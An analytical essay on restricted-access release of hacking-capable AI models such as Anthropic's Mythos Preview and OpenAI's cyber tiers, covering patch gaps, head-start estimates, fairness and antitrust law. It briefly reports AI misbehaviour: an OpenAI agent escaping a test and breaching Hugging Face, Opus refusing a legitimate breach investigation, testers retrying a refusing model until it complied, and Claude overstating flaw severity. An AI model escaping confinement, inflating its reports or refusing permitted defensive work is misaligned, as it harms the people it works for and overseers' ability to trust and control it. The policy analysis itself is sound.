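# Restricted release of AI models with hacking ability, and competition law

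## What restricted release is, and how to judge it

A restricted-access release limits an AI model, or the abilities that make it useful for hacking, to users whom the developer or a government has approved. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, adopted the practice for offensive-capable models, meaning models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot program for people who defend computer systems. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of chosen organizations and had no plans to offer it to the general public. Both programs are meant to let defenders repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Whether that works depends a good deal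 on how attacks on software come about.

### From flaw to attack

Some mistakes in programs, called flaws or vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do things its makers never intended. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash that machine. A flaw like this does nothing until somebody discovers it. While the software's maker doesn't know about a flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

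Whoever finds a flaw still has to do something with it. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses the flaw to attack a system, and writing one can be much harder than making the program crash. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes from the Firefox browser and had it work backwards to the flaws. It produced a crash for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8. (The test ran on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.)

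A flaw is fixed with a patch, a change to the program that removes it. The maker has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and ship it. Then every user has to install it, and this step is slow. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that IT teams often test a patch themselves for fear of crashing their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Xiao and colleagues give Windows Autopatch, an automatic update service, as one of the faster examples. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and factory controllers can wait far longer for a patch.

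Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see what changed, and work out the flaw. Security researchers call such a flaw an "N-day" and use "patch gap" for the time before users install the patch. According to Axios, most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. For years the gap was tolerable because turning a patch into an exploit took scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. It also wrote eight Windows exploits, at about $2,000 apiece, that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes into its public source code before it ships them. In the case of that first Firefox exploit, an attacker with the same model could therefore have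 had a working exploit 18 days before users could install the fix.

### Why the order of access matters

Defenders and attackers want a model with hacking ability to do mostly the same work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how someone gives Mythos Preview a program and a short instruction, and the model studies the code for likely weak points, tests each one, and reports what it found, with a working exploit. Defenders want the exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is real and worth fixing before others. They differ from attackers only in what they do with the results. Because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, a developer cannot prevent misuse simply by allowing defensive requests and refusing offensive ones.

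*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that if attacker and defender get the same model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage because the attacker's path is shorter. The paper treats the contest as a race through a series of steps, each with a fixed chance p of succeeding in any given week. The expected wait for a step is then 1/p weeks, and the expected time for a whole path is the sum of the waits. Both sides have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit, while the defender has to write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for full installation.

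With their estimates for Mythos Preview, the attacker has weekly chances of 0.31 and 0.26 and needs about 7 weeks. The defender has weekly chances of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37 and needs about 10 weeks, including a week for shipping. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, its chances fall to 0.22 and 0.14. It then needs nearly 12 weeks, so the patch goes out first. The head start is the time between approved defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one, and a developer hopes to gain it through restricted release. In the full version of the model, two flaws are in play at once and attackers can study shipped patches. There, the best head start for a release like that of Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing to everyone at once.

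The numbers deserve little weight. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances from a panel of five AI-simulated experts who read benchmark results. By the panel's figures, an attacker with Mythos Preview would need more than three weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but Xiao and colleagues measured hours. Landolt and colleagues also model a single defender who either has the new tool or doesn't, while a real program gives it to only some defenders. The point about order still holds. If anything, the speed of patch-to-exploit work strengthens it, because users have to install the patches before the head start runs out, and it isn't enough for vendors to have written them.

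How long restricted release keeps hacking ability from attackers depends largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking ability. In July 2026, it estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. On October 29, a little under seven months after Glasswing began, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases. This gives only a rough idea of the lag, because the tests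 differ. Attackers may also have quicker routes, such as stealing a closed model or, for a capable state, building one.

### The range of release choices

Developers were deciding how openly to release their models well before hacking became the main worry. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and saw a tension at every level between concentrating power and reducing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale. Five positions matter for models with hacking ability.

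A developer can withhold the model. OpenAI did this temporarily in August 2026, when it delayed a model called Astra that had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Withholding denies the model's abilities to both attackers and defenders, at least until attackers steal the model or a competitor matches it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for favoring defenders in access to AI, uses the term "offensive overhang" for the danger that follows if attackers get similar tools elsewhere.

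The developer can also choose specific organizations and give them the model, as Anthropic did in April. Organizations with early or fuller access are called trusted partners. A short list of partners is easy to supervise, and if they make widely used software, the benefit can spread far beyond them. But everyone else has to rely on the developer's judgment of who belongs on the list.

Under verification, people apply and the developer checks them, which lets in more defenders but also the occasional impostor. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* described automated identity checks for individuals and additional access tiers, with the highest reserved for users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work. Anthropic also moved to verification in October 2026, with a three-tier program that included the Glasswing members.

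General release with safeguards opens the model to everyone but blocks or diverts dangerous requests. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, passes some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. These safeguards can block defenders by mistake. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the breach, but the model refused, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

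When a model's weights are open, no one can favor some users over others by controlling access, but the developer cannot monitor use, keep safeguards in place or withdraw the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied. A developer of open models can still give defenders access first. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

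Firms can also combine these, offering a filtered model to the public and a freer one to verified users. The usual rule of thumb, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states as a principle, is that access should narrow as capability and potential harm grow. This rule is more helpful for deciding how many people should get access than for deciding which people should.

### Three tests

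Here, "security benefit" means the number of attacks that a release prevents, net of the risks it leaves or creates. The number of flaws defenders find is not an adequate measure because, as Mosk points out, finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. A patch also has no protective effect until users install it, and it may reveal a flaw that attackers had missed. Mosk's study of Glasswing measures disclosures, fixes and known exploitation, but could not measure whether users installed the patches. A restricted release must also do better than the developer's other release options, which is a harder standard than doing better than a world without AI.

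A restricted release is fair if the people in charge treat like cases alike, by criteria they have stated, and let those they refuse appeal. Access can be unequal and still fair. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes choosing defenders by how securely they can handle the tool and how much the rest of society depends on them, and by those criteria the maker of an operating system rightly comes before a florist. But two makers of similar firewalls should get the same answer, and if they don't, the one refused should be able to learn why and have the decision reviewed. Hospitals and schools are a harder case because criminals attack them constantly and many have nobody on staff who could safely use a model with hacking ability. Applying a competence criterion evenly would exclude some of those who most need help, so it matters whether they can be protected another way, for instance through their software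 suppliers.

Capture means that rules or access decisions come to serve those who make them or benefit from them instead of the public. The test is whether those who control access gain from excluding others. Making money from the model is not enough, because a developer that charges for access normally earns more by admitting more customers. The concern arises when exclusion itself brings a benefit, as when a developer that sells a security product denies the model to a competitor, an existing partner has a say in whether its rival may join, or an official hands out access as a favor. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The lobbying is good evidence that access is valuable and that somebody has the power to grant it, but not yet that anyone has abused that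 power.

A restricted release can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Limiting access to a dozen giant software firms might prevent many attacks but still be unfair to a firm that narrowly missed the list. A lottery among applicants would be hard for any firm to capture, but it probably wouldn't be much use.

### Older practices, and the basics of antitrust law

Similar problems have come up in vulnerability disclosure, export controls and antitrust law. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, so people in that field have long experience deciding who should learn of a flaw first and how long before everyone else. With the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, governments rather than firms tried to decide who could receive hacking tools. In antitrust cases, courts have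 had to work out when cooperation between competitors, or a refusal to deal with one, does more harm than good.

Antitrust law also binds the AI developers directly. In the United States, the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1, as quoted in a guide by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The FTC is one of the two federal antitrust agencies, along with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Section 2 outlaws monopolization, attempts at it, and conspiracies to achieve it. A firm acting alone can violate only section 2, because section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties. The FTC explains that a firm violates section 2 only if it tries to gain or keep a monopoly by unreasonable methods. Section 2 does not prohibit having a monopoly or charging high prices.

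If one developer decides on its own to turn away a security company, section 2 applies. If two developers agree to turn it away, section 1 applies, and the agreement is called a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott. Section 1 also covers an agreement between a developer and a partner to keep the partner's rival out, and it can cover information exchange, in which competitors share business or technical information. The Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001) notes that private parties who have suffered economic injury can sue, so an excluded company need not wait for the government to act.

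Read literally, section 1 would forbid almost every commercial contract. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, which courts identify in two ways. Under the rule of reason, which FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* traces to the 1911 ruling, a court weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against its business justifications and its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of harm in the particular case. The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up markets and rigging bids. The choice of rule often decides the outcome, because firms can argue that their agreement made software safer only under the rule of reason, and even then they have to connect the safety to competition.

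The European Union's counterparts are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If that object is plain, the authorities need not prove the effects, roughly as under the per se rule. Unlike the per se rule, Article 101 still allows a defense if the firms show that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the gain, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. Article 102 prohibits firms that are already dominant from abusing their position, and it can cover conduct that section 2 does not, such as charging unfairly high prices.

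## Project Glasswing: access for chosen partners

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The first of its three examples was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take over the whole machine. The people who maintain these programs had already fixed all of these flaws.

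For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the full text of a report on the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. The hash doesn't show whether a flaw is real or serious, so at first outsiders mostly had to take Anthropic's word for that.

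### The terms of the program

Anthropic named 11 launch partners. Three run large cloud platforms (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four are best known for hardware (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure the computers and devices on their networks, and do penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

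Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. They could buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners also sold access to the model.

Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could therefore spend up to $25 in credits on finding more flaws for every $1 in cash meant to help maintainers cope with them. In hindsight, this proportion looks wrong, because there turned out to be far more flaws than people could check and repair.

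The partners were to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. It published an update on day 45, along with a dashboard that tracks its own work on open-source software. The update gave totals and a few examples. Anthropic said that detailing the partners' findings before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk.

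### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations, from more than 15 countries, would join the original 50 or so. The expansion was meant to add members in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which the first group had few of. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic said it chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

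In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, so it reached at most one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that it had not built safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. From then on, Anthropic was restricting the hacking abilities rather than the whole class of model. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, or Anthropic may have accepted weaker ones than it first had in mind. Later in June, a US export-control order suspended access to both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic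 moved the Glasswing partners into a tiered verification program.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

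Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot count the flaws that a company like Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches. A fix in Windows or in a Cisco router protects far more people than a fix in most open-source projects, so there is less public evidence for the part of Glasswing that probably did the most good than for the rest.

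Much more information is available about open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and has published counts since May. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated its vulnerability disclosure dashboard on November 2.

| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
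|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Most of the drop between the first row and the last occurs because people have to check the findings. The model produces a candidate, which may be a real flaw or a false alarm. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and they judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without this check, often because a maintainer has asked for everything. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way by November.

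The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write the patch. Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

Anthropic gave three explanations for that low number. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow for a fix. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. The November figures show that timing alone wasn't the problem. Even if all 629 patches went to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that batch after more than five months. Anthropic has since removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals (*About this dashboard*,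 2026), so the true maximum is probably a bit higher.

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 reported flaws a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458, though many will turn out not to need a patch.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has been the most persistent critic of these numbers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, with only 15 new fixes since early September. The 217 are the flaws that Anthropic had marked "fixed" in its ledger, which has one entry per flaw. Cornelißen compared this with the dashboard's total of 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's researcher had noted in September that the dashboard total was 421. By that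 measure, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in two months, so fixing was slow but hadn't stalled. Dividing by 37,966 is also a little unfair, since most of those candidates have never reached a maintainer.

VulnCheck has a stronger case on the quality of the reports. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for instance, no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those grades to 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

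The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, had a worse experience than the averages suggest. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Since late October, the maintainers have required reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly, because of what they call an "avalanche" of them. Curl is an unusually hard target, and a less thoroughly checked program would presumably have more real flaws left to find. But maintainers also have to check false reports, which leaves them less time to write patches.

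In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic conceded in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with a free scanner that open-source projects can opt into, with maintainers sorting through the results themselves. This is better than sending projects reports they didn't request, but it leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

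Companies that scan their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a product built on Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole period up to November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade outside volunteers or coordinate disclosure.

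### How much better the model was

If earlier models could have found the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than Anthropic implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out around the same time, was two to three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks so nearly solved that they could no longer separate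 good models from better ones.

AISI also tested the model on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent must break into step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

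Epoch AI could not firmly establish whether Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to be informative, so Epoch AI looked at public records. At 21 notable organizations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could a similar model with far more money behind it, since Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search. Separating the two explanations would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code, and Epoch AI had no such comparison.

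Older models may already have been good at finding security flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it, depending on how much of the surrounding code the model has to search. The curl project had used several AI scanners before it tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw.

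Epoch AI tentatively thought Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Garrity's later figures make the severity claim look doubtful, at least when measured against maintainers' judgments, though Claude may still have judged severity better than its predecessors. Fewer false alarms would help a lot because reviewers are scarce.

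The result matters for restricted release because defenders mainly need to find a flaw, which they can often fix without a full exploit, while attackers need the exploit. If Mythos Preview's main advance was in writing exploits, then restricting it kept a substantial capability from attackers, and many defenders outside the program could have found a good share of the same flaws with public models.

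### How long the head start lasted

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In July, it estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. Counting from April 7, the defenders' head start would have ended between early August and early November.

There was reason to expect catching up to take longer, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than most. On a naive reading of Epoch AI's trend, other leading developers would have needed 7 months to catch up and open-weight models a further 4 to 7, or 11 to 14 months in all. In July this looked plausible. AISI and its American counterpart had tested Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

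Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges with stronger defenses than the old ones. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. So by November, anyone with enough computing power could run a model about as good as Mythos Preview at this kind of task. The original partners had a head start of about seven months, plus the few weeks that many of them had used the model before the announcement. The partners who joined in June had about five months.

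Cyber ranges test whether a model can work its way through a network. They are weaker evidence of whether it can find new flaws or write exploits for them, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still trail Mythos Preview in those skills. Moonshot also tried to make the model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

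Some attackers were already using AI before November. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise is therefore a poor test of Glasswing, because the partners were mostly looking for unknown flaws, while these attackers seem to have succeeded mostly against organizations that had neglected basic security.

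VulnCheck identified 442 flaws with a CVE, the standard public record for a known vulnerability, that it could credit Anthropic with finding. It found evidence of real attacks on only two. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let a stranger read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a very successful program would also produce a low number, because users would have installed the patches before attackers learned of the flaws. We can't tell which happened without some idea of how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

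### What the head start leaves exposed

A simple calculation helps to show who gains from a head start. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that defenders find F flaws, that maintainers or vendors patch a share p of them before attackers catch up, and that a share u of users install each patch by then. A typical user is then protected against a share p × u of the flaws, and the exposure that remains is

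F × (1 − p × u).

Every case uses F = 1,000. The open-source rows start from p = 0.12, roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November. All other values are invented.

| Who is exposed | p | u | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner running its own cloud service | 0.90 | 0.95 | 145 |
| An outsider using a partner's product | 0.90 | 0.50 | 550 |
| An outsider using open-source software | 0.12 | 0.50 | 940 |
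| The same outsider, if users install patches faster | 0.12 | 0.90 | 892 |
| The same outsider, if maintainers get more help | 0.50 | 0.50 | 750 |

The partner does best because it both writes the patch and installs it on its own machines. The outsider who uses a partner's product gets real protection without access to the model, but only if the outsider or an automatic update installs the patch in time. On these numbers, the head start helps very little with open-source software. This affects partners too, since nearly all of them use open-source software, although a large company can repair its own copy without waiting for the maintainer.

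The formula also suggests where more effort would help. Raising p by ten percentage points through better patching closes F × 0.1 × u flaws, and raising u by ten points through better installation closes F × 0.1 × p. For the open-source user, better patching closes 50 flaws and better installation only 12, so the money should go to maintainers. For a partner's customer, better installation helps more, closing 90 flaws compared with 50 for better patching.

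The model simplifies by treating all flaws as equally dangerous and by counting flaws that no attacker would ever have found. More seriously, it treats an uninstalled patch as merely useless. Attackers can work backwards from a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a high p with a low u may be worse than the table suggests. The danger is greatest for the partners' customers, who get a great many patches at once. One of Palo Alto Networks' releases in the spring had over five times as many patches as usual.

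### The argument over a small group

Anthropic restricted the model mainly because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing it. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the most important defenders to get an advantage first. In June it estimated that many such models would arrive in 6 to 12 months.

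A small group serves these aims fairly well, as long as its members make software that many others use. Anthropic can also check that each of 50 partners can keep the model and its findings secure, which matters when the findings are working attacks on that software.

The shortage of reviewers is another argument, though a limited one, for restricting access to a small group. If thousands of organizations had scanned the same open-source projects in April, maintainers would have received even more reports, many of them duplicates. That is a good reason to coordinate who scans other people's code, but not to stop a company from scanning its own code, where it can fix what it finds.

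Critics object that Anthropic never properly explained whom it chose. In April it named 11 partners and described the other 40 or so in half a sentence. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program, but the announcement offered companies no such route. The June criterion was an improvement, since an organization can at least ask whether an attack on its code would be catastrophic. Anthropic may have met the fairness standard of treating similar organizations alike, but outsiders can't check because it did not name the 150 newcomers. It also described no way to appeal.

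The criterion also favors large companies, because few small ones have code that 100 million people depend on. This is easy to defend on security grounds, but access was also commercially valuable. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. It and CrowdStrike sell security products, and smaller rivals without access had to compete with them using weaker tools. The antitrust scholar Madhavi Singh has criticized the arrangement on competition grounds. Anthropic could have reduced the partners' advantage without admitting everyone, for example by letting them use the model to secure their products but not to sell new services based on it.

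Some critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings about the danger were a form of advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who similarly complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody outside the company could evaluate.

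Schneier's claim about finding flaws goes further than the evidence. Epoch AI found that question still open, though it found a large advance on exploits. The complaint about secrecy is only partly right, because AISI, a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales, measured the jump in its own tests. But the complaint is right about the partners' results, since Anthropic is the only source for the figure of 10,000 serious flaws and has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic could publish how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, and for how many of them users have installed the patches, without giving attackers anything they could use.

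Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like this one. That body could choose the partners and audit their results, which would answer much of the objection about selection and some of the objection about marketing. But it would need people who understand the software well enough to judge the applicants, and many of those people work for the companies that want access.

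## Access by verification: the OpenAI and Anthropic programs

OpenAI opened its verification program, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Anthropic also took applications through its Cyber Verification Program, but the program did not include the Mythos models until October 2026. Both companies now have several tiers, and at higher tiers the model refuses less and applicants have to prove more.

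### OpenAI: from identity checks to Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber began because OpenAI's automated filters for hacking were also stopping honest work by defenders. In February, OpenAI started letting people avoid some of these interruptions by proving who they were. According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, individuals send a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. A few organizations could also get more permissive models, by invitation only.

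A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced new higher tiers and a goal of reaching thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

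In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated what each level of access allowed, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered to write a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit but wouldn't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, ran the attack and broke into a test server. OpenAI said that this preview was meant mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

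OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for vulnerability research, testing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. Blue removes the filters around a general model, but the model still refuses some requests because OpenAI trained it to. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer requests.

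OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2% under Blue. Blue isn't really meant for such requests, so it may still be useful for everyday defense, but a penetration tester would gain very little from it.

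OpenAI has become stricter with individuals since August, when they could still apply for Red. Now only organizations can. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, describes as focused on affordability. On the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, verified individuals get the same safeguards as everyone else. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires a separate approval even for organizations that already have Red. Astra's critical hacking abilities give OpenAI a safety reason for these limits, but the limits keep the best models out of the most open part of the program.

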